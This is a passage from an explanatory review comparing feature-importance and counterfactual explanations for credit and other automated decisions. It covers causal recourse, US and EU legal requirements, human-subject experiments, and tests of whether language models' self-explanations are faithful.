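Changing one feature can also change others in ways that work against a person. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn that growing rice on higher ground would improve the predicted yield. Higher ground is colder, which may cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing exactly the features in a counterfactual generally produces the stated result only if those features don't affect any others. People's finances rarely meet this condition.

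Their method searches for the set of actions that requires the least effort instead of the nearest input. It can also separate three kinds of feature that simpler methods tend to merge: those a person cannot change, such as her race; those she can change directly, such as her bank balance; and those she can only influence, such as her credit score, which she can affect through her salary and savings. If she borrows money from her family to raise her bank balance, she would normally go on saving from her salary, so the equations should include both the loan and the savings.

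Karimi and colleagues tested their causal method on four features of the German Credit data (sex, age, loan amount and repayment period). For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the recommendation from an ordinary counterfactual search was to wait six years. The causal recommendation was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary recommendations took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

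The causal method was certain to do at least as well as ordinary counterfactuals, because it can choose the same actions they recommend and so never requires more effort if its equations are right. The experiment therefore measures only how much effort the method saves, which depends on how the researchers measured effort. They divided each change by the feature's range in the data, a kind of scaling that Barocas and colleagues criticise. The equations came from linear regressions on the same data, and nobody checked whether real borrowers who followed the advice got their loans.

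The method's main practical weakness is its need for a complete and correct causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a model is often unavailable and reports a proof that no method can guarantee recourse without one. It also describes a later approach that needs only to know which features influence which, not the equations relating them, and finds recourse with high probability but not certainty.

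Markou and colleagues try to infer these influences automatically. Their program uses rules from experts, but it also tests statistically which features remain related when others are held fixed, and draws a causal graph from the results. It then penalises counterfactuals in which unconnected features vary together or connected ones do not. This should remove some implausible advice, but a penalty on how features vary together is much weaker than an equation for what happens when a person changes one of them.

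Several counterfactuals, with a statement of what must stay the same, would help a refused applicant more than a list of the four main reasons for her refusal. Whether she could rely on any of the counterfactuals depends on facts about her life that the lender does not know, and on a commitment to honour them that the lender may not want to make.

### What US law requires

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a compliance guide from America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. It would therefore not be enough to tell the refused applicant that she scored 3.0 against a limit of 0.

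The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of enquiries. These factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal.

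The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be accurate but need not be very informative. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must give the actual reason even when an applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". If a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

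ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how exact the stated reason for a refusal has to be. A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good credit score and enough income, because it could not establish that the income would continue. "Insufficient income" would be an inaccurate reason under Regulation B, so the journal suggests wording about the continuation or stability of income.

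The CFPB comments describe two ways to choose reasons for a refusal from a scoring system. In both, the lender selects the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, taken over either all applicants or those who only just passed. In a linear model, the shortfall on a factor is its Shapley value with that average as the reference value. US regulators thus described a feature-importance explanation in 1985, before SHAP existed.

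The two methods can produce different lists. Suppose the reference applicant in the loan model represents the average of all applicants. Suppose also that applicants who only just pass ask for £19,000 and earn £45,000 on average, and otherwise match the reference applicant. Their average score is -0.04.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
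| Loan amount | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Low income | 1.2 | 2.04 |
| Short credit history | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Card utilisation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recent enquiries | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The loan amount ranks first in one column but is not among the top four in the other, where the debt ratio takes its place. The comments permit both methods and any other that gives substantially similar results.

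Barocas and colleagues object that neither method uses the threshold as its point of comparison. This is slightly too strong, because people who only just passed are close to the threshold. In a linear model, the applicant's eight contributions relative to them therefore add up to almost exactly her margin, here 3.04 compared with 3.0. But the objection still holds for the list she receives, which contains neither the numbers nor their total.

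Some scholars have suggested that a counterfactual would satisfy Regulation B, which fits Congress's aim of telling rejected applicants where their applications were deficient. But the comments on the regulation forbid omitting any principal reason, and the counterfactual {loan amount, income} omits a credit history that added 0.7 to the score. Since neither the statute nor the regulation defines "principal" precisely, a lender that sent only a counterfactual would take a legal risk.

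In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied the notice requirements to decisions based on complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders using artificial intelligence could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not specifically and accurately describe the refusal. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

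The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statements about complex models, but the regulation and the comments still require lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, whatever scoring system they use. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone has no exemption. The consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn guidance in court.

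Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). They remove references to discrimination by effect, narrow the rule against discouraging applicants, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The law firm's summary lists no change to the notice of reasons.

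States can require more. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of artificial intelligence in decisions that affect customers. Banks must show a refused customer all the data the system used and give her a way to correct errors. The refused applicant would see her eight feature values without their weights. This is neither a ranking nor a counterfactual, but it is what she needs if one of the values is wrong.

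### What EU law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this is a right to an explanation. Barocas and colleagues report that the official body of data protection authorities read the regulation as requiring at least explanations of specific decisions, and that Wachter and her co-authors thought counterfactuals could satisfy it.

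The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not meet the requirement.

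The Court then remarked that it could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to the definition of a counterfactual. For the refused applicant, "a request for £5,000 would have succeeded" would fit the description, but "loan amount contributed 2.0" would not. The Court offered this as one possible way to inform people. It did not require counterfactuals, rule out importance scores, or say which of several counterfactuals a company should choose.

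Companies cannot refuse just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Leaving that decision to an authority or court rather than the lender partly answers the concern that detailed explanations expose the model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Main elements" is closer to US principal reasons than to a counterfactual. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so a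 person covered by the GDPR ruling may not need it.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the earlier of which applies to uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is unclear how far a refused applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

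### What a model relies on overall

A developer is usually less interested in one applicant than in whether the model works for sensible reasons. Feature importance suits this question because the numbers can be combined over many cases. Simply adding them up does not work. If the reference values are averages, a linear model's contributions for each feature sum to zero, because the applicants above the average cancel out those below it. Developers therefore average the absolute values over $n$ cases:

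$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x_i)\bigr| .$$

In a linear model, $I_j$ is the size of the feature's weight multiplied by the feature's average distance from its reference value. A feature ranks highly if it has a large weight and varies a lot among applicants. Counterfactuals are harder to summarize this directly because of the problems with counting how often each feature changes.

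Average importance can hide a feature that matters a lot to a few people. Suppose a fraud warning adds 5 points to the score but appears in one application out of 1,000, and its reference value is "no warning". Its average importance is 0.005. A feature that moves every score by 0.2 would rank far above it, although the warning determines the outcome in nearly every case where it appears.

Developers of image classifiers have dealt with this problem by sorting importance maps instead of averaging them. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups images whose maps look alike, so that each group may represent a different strategy the model has learned. It can expose a shortcut, which is a misleading clue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention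 a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Another, meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, relied on markers that showed which hospital had taken the image. Ordinary accuracy tests miss such faults because the test images usually contain the same clue.

### What caused a particular error

A counterfactual is often more useful than a feature-importance explanation to a developer investigating a particular wrong decision, because it shows which evidence the model would have had to lack to get the case right. For example, Martens and Provost's classifier wrongly passed an adult page because of the words "watch" and "bikini". A developer could look for training pages that led the model to associate those words with harmless pages.

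A developer can use a counterfactual to start looking for a fault, but it does not identify the right repair. Deleting the weights for "watch" and "bikini" might correct this page but cause errors on pages that sell watches or swimwear. Several errors whose counterfactuals share the same words are better evidence of a fault than a single error.

Delzer and Bender compared five ways to repair image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. They made the task hard by using little data and a misleading clue that accompanied the correct answer in nearly all training and validation images. They tested the methods on both artificial and real images.

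Three of the methods build on explanation techniques. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training data to break the link between the clue and the answer. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find the direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to the clue. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the model and penalizes sensitivity to it. The remaining two methods do not use explanations. Group DRO trains the model to do well on its worst group of images, and Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a balanced sample.

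The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD improved the models most consistently. CFKD was also the only one of the five that did not need labels showing which images contained the clue. Delzer and Bender tested the other methods once with correct labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the clue, so a developer relying on it might never find the shortcut she wanted to remove.

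This is encouraging for counterfactuals, but the study did not directly compare the two kinds of explanation. It ranked methods for correcting shortcuts, and SpRAy was its only automatic tool for finding them. Bender is also first author on the paper that introduced CFKD, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence. Because few images lacked the clue, choosing settings for any of the methods on validation data was also unreliable.

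### What an auditor can prove

An auditor who suspects discrimination can use counterfactuals to prove it in individual cases. If changing only an applicant's sex turns a refusal into a loan, the model treats two otherwise identical people differently, regardless of the averages or reference values the lender cites. Failing to find such a case is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't discriminate.

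Suppose a linear model adds a penalty of 0.3 to every woman's score. Changing sex alone reverses a woman's refusal only if she was refused by 0.3 points or less. If she was refused by 3.0 points, no single-feature counterfactual reveals the penalty. Her importance list does, provided that it compares her with men, because sex contributes 0.3 to every woman's score, however far she is from the threshold. An auditor would therefore use importance scores to look for a small penalty across a group, and counterfactuals to identify the women who were refused a loan because of it.

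Both checks can miss discrimination through a proxy, such as a part-time job or a postcode that is correlated with sex or race. Changing the recorded sex does not change the proxy, and an importance list may show only a plausible-looking contribution from the job. The auditor then needs the kind of causal model that Karimi and colleagues propose, or at least data on how the feature varies between groups.

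| Purpose | Better-suited explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what counted most against an applicant | Importance | It ranks every feature, including those she cannot change. |
| Learning what would have reversed a refusal | Counterfactual | It takes the threshold into account. |
| Planning another application | Several counterfactuals, with causal information | One action can change several features, and applicants differ in what they can do. |
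| Giving principal reasons under Regulation B | Importance | The official comments describe comparisons with a reference group. |
| Answering a request under the GDPR | Counterfactual, with an account of the procedure | The Court accepted that information about variations in the data may be enough. |
| Checking what a model relies on overall | Importance, averaged or grouped over cases | The numbers can be combined, although averages hide rare features. |
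| Tracing one wrong decision | Counterfactual | It names evidence without which the model would have been right. |
| Detecting a small penalty on a group | Importance, with a suitable reference | The penalty appears even in cases far from the threshold. |
| Proving that a protected feature changed a decision | Counterfactual | One altered case is enough. |

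## What do experiments with people show?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be of no use to its reader, but researchers seldom check whether it helps. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 count in which only 7% of the papers that proposed a counterfactual method had tested it on people.

Experiments have measured how well people predict what the model will do, whether they know when to trust it, whether they know what to change to get a different result, and how satisfied they are. An explanation that improves one of these outcomes often leaves the others unchanged.

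Several experiments used both counterfactuals and importance scores. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) uses two prediction tasks, one on a subject familiar to most people and one on an unfamiliar subject. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) covers risk assessments of defendants awaiting trial. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports an experiment with stroke therapists and students.

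Psychologists compared counterfactuals with causal explanations in a related series of four experiments. They invented a phone app, SafeLimit, that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group might read that a woman would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, while the other might read that she was under the limit because she had drunk little. The causal sentence names one feature and gives no number, so it is only a rough substitute for an importance list.

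| Experiment | Participants | Task | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | 782 | Predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | None, importance for the whole model, importance for the case, similar cases, counterfactuals |
| Wang and Yin | 561 | Predict whether spruce or fir is the main tree in an area | The same five |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 559 | Rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 0 to 10 | None, SHAP (full or short list), counterfactuals (any feature or three features) |
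| Lee and Chew | 7 therapists, 10 students | Score stroke survivors' arm movements | SHAP, or SHAP with counterfactuals |
| Röber and colleagues | 236 | Estimate house prices | None, SHAP, single counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals |
| SafeLimit | 720 in four experiments | Predict the app's decision, or make one's own | Counterfactual or causal sentence |

### House prices and interval counterfactuals

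The most recent of these comparisons, by Röber and colleagues, included interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value. Any combination of values within the ranges changes the decision. The refused applicant might learn, for example, that she would get the loan if she asked for £8,000 to £10,000 and had an income of £37,000 to £40,000. Even the least favourable combination, £10,000 and £37,000, brings her score down to -0.08.

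The model was a random forest that predicted prices from ten features of synthetic Dutch houses. A price is not a yes-or-no decision, so the counterfactuals showed what would have made the prediction €50,000 lower. Each participant saw only one type of explanation and went through three stages:

1. For 20 houses, they saw the features, the model's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
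2. For another 20, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's price. They then saw the answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to rely on the model's estimate or make their own. In half of these cases, three features were hidden.

The table compares each group with the people who received no explanation. Errors are in standardised units, and a p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

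| Outcome | SHAP | Single counterfactual | Interval counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the price, stage 1 | -0.10 (p = 0.16) | -0.12 (p = 0.08) | -0.16 (p < 0.05) |
| Error in estimating the model's price, stage 2 | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choosing the model, all features visible | no significant difference | no significant difference | more often (p < 0.01) |
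| Choosing the model, some features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the group with no explanation. The three explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, as Röber and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion, so the results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. In the first stage, intervals beat single counterfactuals by only 0.04 units, and single counterfactuals beat SHAP by 0.03. With about 59 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences of this size.

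Seeing intervals probably changed the group's average rate of choosing the model much less than the coefficient of 3.99 suggests. Taken literally, the coefficient means that seeing intervals multiplied a participant's odds of choosing the model by about 54. But the statistical model gives each participant a separate starting point, and coefficients in such models become large when people differ a lot from one another.

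### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. In the second stage of the house-price experiment, participants saw the model's answer and an explanation after every guess, but no explanation made them significantly better at guessing.

In the first SafeLimit experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions with explanations and then predicted 16 new ones. Counterfactual and causal explanations led to equally accurate predictions. Knowledge of the subject made more difference. Some participants saw the same calculation presented as a chemical safety app with unfamiliar feature names. They predicted 56% of its decisions correctly, compared with 66% for the alcohol version and the 50% expected from guessing.

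A later experiment reversed all the alcohol app's decisions and explanations, so that the app cleared drivers who were over the limit. After seeing 16 of these reversed decisions, people correctly predicted only 42% of the app's new decisions, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have predicted what a sensible app would decide instead of what this one would. Much of the 66% in the first experiment may therefore reflect what people already knew about alcohol rather than what they had learned about the app.

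### Knowing when to trust it

Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand a model, show them when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust, so that they relied on the model when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. Their participants judged 32 cases in which the model's confidence varied. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one.

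The extended study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that many explanations met none of the three aims when people knew little about the subject. When people knew more, importance scores for the individual case met more of the aims, even if the model was complex. This favours importance scores over counterfactuals for people with some knowledge of the subject.

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied reoffending, but their results were less favourable to explanations of either kind. Their participants rated 30 defendants each, and every rating received a score of

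$$1-(f-o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the rating expressed as a probability and $o$ is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 otherwise. A rating of 7 out of 10 for someone who reoffended therefore scores 0.91. People without any help from the model averaged about 0.71, while the model itself scored 0.80. The last column shows how much of that gap each group closed.

| Participants saw the model's score and | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
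|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 0.76 | 56% |
| full SHAP list | 0.76 | 54% |
| short SHAP list | 0.75 | 47% |
| counterfactuals changing any feature | 0.75 | 45% |
| counterfactuals changing only three features | 0.74 | 38% |

No explanation helped participants significantly more than the model's score alone. Counterfactuals were poorly suited to the task because they showed what would move a defendant across the line between 5 and 6, but participants had to choose a number from the whole scale.

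When the model was wrong, counterfactuals that could change any feature were the only explanations that significantly improved people's ratings. They may have helped by exposing odd behaviour in the model. One participant lost confidence in the model after seeing that more juvenile charges would have lowered a defendant's risk score.

People who saw these counterfactuals were also the only ones whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. Only people who saw the full SHAP list had an opinion of the model's fairness that matched the fairness they had experienced. Each kind of explanation may therefore help with a different judgement, but these were the only two significant results among 20 similar tests, and about one would be expected by chance alone.

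Lee and Chew found a larger benefit from counterfactuals. Their participants, who were therapists and students, watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a cup to the mouth and scored each movement, first alone and then with the model's advice. They always saw the three most important features according to SHAP, and in half the cases they also saw counterfactuals. Wrong advice lowered the therapists' accuracy by 8.6 points with SHAP alone but only 2.8 with counterfactuals added. The students' accuracy fell by 18.0 points with SHAP alone and 14.0 with counterfactuals added.

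In 136 judgements per condition, participants made 29 more correct decisions with counterfactuals. Students accounted for 24 of these. The therapists' gain of five was significant only at the 10% level.

The model's advice was wrong in five of every eight cases, so anything that made people more sceptical would have improved their results. Correct advice helped therapists more clearly when it came with counterfactuals, and students more clearly when it came with SHAP alone. The experiment tested counterfactuals only as an addition to importance scores, so it gives no evidence that they would work better as a replacement.

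The house-price participants used the model more, but this is not evidence of better calibration either. They generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model was usually sensible. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not distinguish people who trusted it blindly from people who had learned when to trust it.

### Knowing what to change

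None of the experiments in the first table put people in the position of the refused applicant, who has to decide what to change. The second SafeLimit experiment came closest. In it, 173 people had to imagine that the data described them and decide whether they would drive. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

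Counterfactuals worked better for cases under the limit and causal explanations worked better for cases over it, so in both situations the more helpful explanation was the one that mentioned being over the limit. If the same held for loans, a refused applicant would learn more from the reason for her refusal than from being told how she could have succeeded. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and it rests on only eight cases of each kind.

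In a two-day study reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people faced realistic credit application scenarios and evaluated possible counterfactuals. The results supported measuring how much effort each change takes separately for each person, because an applicant and the model's designer may disagree about it. This supports the objection by Barocas and colleagues that a standard distance measure ignores people's circumstances. However, the participants did not have to carry out the changes, so the study cannot show whether the advice they preferred would have got them a loan.

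### Feeling satisfied

People often like counterfactuals more than the other results justify. In the first SafeLimit experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. The type of explanation accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. The preference disappeared when the app's decisions were wrong.

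Röber and colleagues describe the same split in earlier research. People consistently favour counterfactuals when asked for their opinion, but tests of understanding give conflicting results. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found no relationship between how useful participants considered an explanation and how well they rated defendants. An explanation that people like but don't learn from could lead them to trust a model too much.

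Researchers still often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them, because ratings are easy to collect. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 people each rated 12 counterfactuals on a four-point scale for qualities such as satisfaction.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses how 206 people rated counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Five of these qualities (coherence, complexity, understandability, completeness and fairness) together accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction. The same people gave all the ratings, so part of this relationship may exist only because people who like an explanation rate it highly on everything.

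### Do people do better with fewer features?

Researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. Sun and colleagues support this by claiming that people can handle only seven items at once, plus or minus two. They take the number from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller and treat five to seven features as the maximum for an explanation.

Miller's number, seven, comes from research on memory and perception and concerns how many items a person can hold in mind. The limit for explanations could be higher, because someone reading a refusal letter can look back at it. It could also be lower, because a counterfactual requires the reader to understand that several changes work only in combination, as well as to remember the features.

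Ibrahim and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, which does not show an advantage for the shorter explanation. Their full SHAP list covered up to six features, while the short one gave only the strongest feature on each side. People with the full list closed 54% of the gap between unaided ratings and the model, compared with 47% for the short list. The researchers did not report whether this difference was significant.

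Comparing the two sets of counterfactuals gives less evidence about length, because both groups saw three counterfactuals per defendant. For one group, the search could change all six features, and for the other only age, previous convictions and the severity of the charge. Restricting the search in this way can force larger changes without making the explanation shorter. Several participants also disliked the restricted version's emphasis on age.

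Even the full SHAP list had fewer than seven features, so the experiment could not test Miller's limit. A proper test would vary the number of features from well below seven to well above it and keep the model, cases and type of explanation the same. None of the experiments in the first table did this. Lee and Chew showed three SHAP features to avoid overwhelming people, but did not compare three with any other number.

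### The counterfactuals people make themselves

In 2023, Eoin Delaney and co-authors published experiments in which people made their own counterfactuals by altering images. A nearest-input search stops just across the decision boundary, but Sun and colleagues report that the participants' counterfactuals were far from it and looked like typical members of the other class.

This weakens the assumption that the smallest change is the best explanation. Inputs just across the boundary are often unusual and do not clearly belong to either class. For example, an image halfway between two handwritten digits may change a program's answer without looking like either digit. In the loan example, asking for £5,000 puts the applicant exactly on the threshold, but someone describing a successful applicant would more naturally describe a person like the reference applicant, who scores -1.0.

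The finding is stronger evidence against choosing the explanation with the shortest distance than against choosing the one with the fewest features. The set {loan amount, income} changes only two features, but it moves both all the way to ordinary values. Sun and colleagues use Delaney's results to argue that explanations based on typical values are easier to understand. But changing every feature to its typical value would make the explanation longer, because the applicant differs from the reference applicant on all eight features.

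It is also unclear how far these results apply to advice. A person redrawing an image loses nothing by changing more of it, but a loan applicant has to earn every extra pound of income. She may still want the smallest change that works, even if a typical successful application would teach her more about the lender. People also may not learn best from the kind of counterfactuals they make themselves. Intervals extend past the decision boundary, some way towards typical cases, but in the house-price experiment they were not significantly better than single counterfactuals.

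People also focus on different features when they imagine counterfactuals than when they explain causes. The psychologists David Mandel and Darrin Lehman found in 1996 that when people were asked what caused a car crash, they tended to name a strong cause, such as a drunk driver. When they imagined how the crash might not have happened, they tended to change a background condition, such as the victim's route home. This difference is similar to the one between importance scores and counterfactuals.

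### Small samples, invented tasks and mixed results

The wider literature is also divided. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports benefits from counterfactuals when people work in a team with a computer agent. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions because some had found that explanations improved people's performance and others almost no effect.

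Differences between the participants may explain part of this. In Lee and Chew's experiment, wrong advice harmed students much more than therapists, but there were only seven therapists, too few for a precise comparison. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compared counterfactual and causal explanations for smart homes and similar environments, had only 17 participants, all recruited through personal contacts. Most of the larger studies used online workers who had no stake in the decisions.

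Online workers may also have paid little attention. Participants in the house-price experiment spent about 25 minutes on a survey and 70 houses, so they had roughly 20 seconds to read each house's ten features and any explanation. Men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less often, and the researchers could not explain this by age, education or experience with AI. They had not designed the experiment to study gender, so the difference may not recur, but it was clearer than any they found between SHAP and the two kinds of counterfactual.

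## What happens when a language model is asked for each kind of explanation?

In the earlier examples, a separate program such as SHAP or SEDC explains the classifier. A large language model, a program that learns to continue a piece of writing from huge amounts of text, can both classify a text and explain its answer. A user can ask it whether a film review is positive, and then which words mattered most. The reply is a rough importance list, usually without numbers. The user can also ask for a counterfactual, the smallest edit to the review that would change the model's answer. Researchers call both replies self-explanations.

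Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, estimate that SHAP or LIME needs 100 to 1,000 calls to the model to explain one classification, while asking the model to explain its own answer can take a single prompt. But a language model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can sound right without describing what determined the answer.

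### Checking a self-explanation

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, test self-explanations by running the model again. In their example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answers no when asked whether a candidate is a good fit for a senior software job. They ask it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would answer yes, and it replaces the candidate's biology degree with one in computer science. They then give it the edited résumé in a fresh session, because a model that can still see the request for a "yes" may answer yes because of that request. The model answers yes, so the edit passes.

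To test an importance list, the researchers ask the model for the words without which nobody could determine the class. They replace each of these words with a redaction marker and repeat the original classification question, which allows the answer "unknown". The list passes if the model can no longer classify the text. In a third style of explanation, redaction, the model blacks out the important words itself.

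The test of the importance list is a counterfactual test, because it checks whether removing all the listed words changes the answer. It doesn't check whether the list ranks those words correctly. It also doesn't check whether removing fewer of them would be enough, so a list of every word in the review would pass.

Madsen and colleagues compared the three styles on two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon and one of Mistral. On film reviews, counterfactuals passed most reliably for Llama 2, importance lists for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon. Results also varied by task. The larger Llama 2's counterfactuals passed only on film reviews, while its importance lists passed only on simple questions about where people are and on judging whether one text implies another. Rewording the requests made little difference. These models are now several generations old, but the method of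 checking is still in use.

### How often the edits work, and how large they are

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They asked each model to edit a text so that its answer would change to a specified alternative, then checked in a fresh session whether it did. The table gives the median across the models, with the range in brackets. Edit size is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements divided by the length of the original or edited text, whichever is longer. It includes only successful edits.

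| Task | Edits that worked | Size of those edits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decisions about a person, such as granting a loan | 84% (33–90%) | 30% (14–61%) |
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 60% (6–100%) | 13% (5–69%) |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 82% (65–88%) | 45% (34–57%) |
| Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 94% (42–99%) | 59% (42–80%) |
| Relation between two sentences | 72% (23–91%) | 38% (29–45%) |
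| School mathematics problems | 4% (0–13%) | 6% (5–79%) |

The income row leaves out the smaller Gemma model, which almost never produced an edit.

Mathematics was hardest because the edited problem had to have one particular number as its answer. In one case, Llama was asked to edit a problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed a weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when given the edited problem.

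The film-review edits worked most often, but they typically changed more than half of the sentence. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried having the model first name the parts of the text behind its answer and then change only those. For the larger Llama on the yes/no decisions, this reduced the size of the edits from 30% to 11%, but the share that worked fell from 90% to 47%. The procedure did not shorten edits on every task.

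Leaving the earlier conversation visible during the check raised the larger Gemma's success rate on the mathematics problems from 6% to 85%. A user who tests an edit in the same chat may therefore get false reassurance.

### Edits that are valid or minimal, but seldom both

Nobody can confirm that an edit to free text is the smallest that would change a model's answer, because there are too many possible sentences to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by writing small tables of data as text. One of their three tasks was to say whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They ran each model on all 1,600 combinations of these features, so they knew the smallest change that would flip its answer.

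They measured how far an edit overshot. If $x$ is the original case, $x'$ the model's edit and $x^*$ the nearest case with the other answer, the excess distance is

$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^*).$$

The distance $d$ is the average change across features, with each change divided by that feature's range, so two points at opposite extremes of every feature have $d = 1$.

The seven models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each received two kinds of request, one for any counterfactual and one for the smallest counterfactual.

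| Result | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the answer, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Edits that matched the true smallest change, all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| o3: edits that changed the answer | 100% | about 40% |
| o3: excess distance on income, house prices and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

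When o3 was asked to change a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data, with the maximum value for all four features, in 46% of cases. The equivalent advice to the refused loan applicant would be to request the smallest loan on record and have the highest income. Following that advice would get her the loan, but it wouldn't show her where the threshold is. When asked for the smallest change, the models suggested changes that were too small. This is like telling her that a request for £9,000 would succeed when she would have to go down to £5,000.

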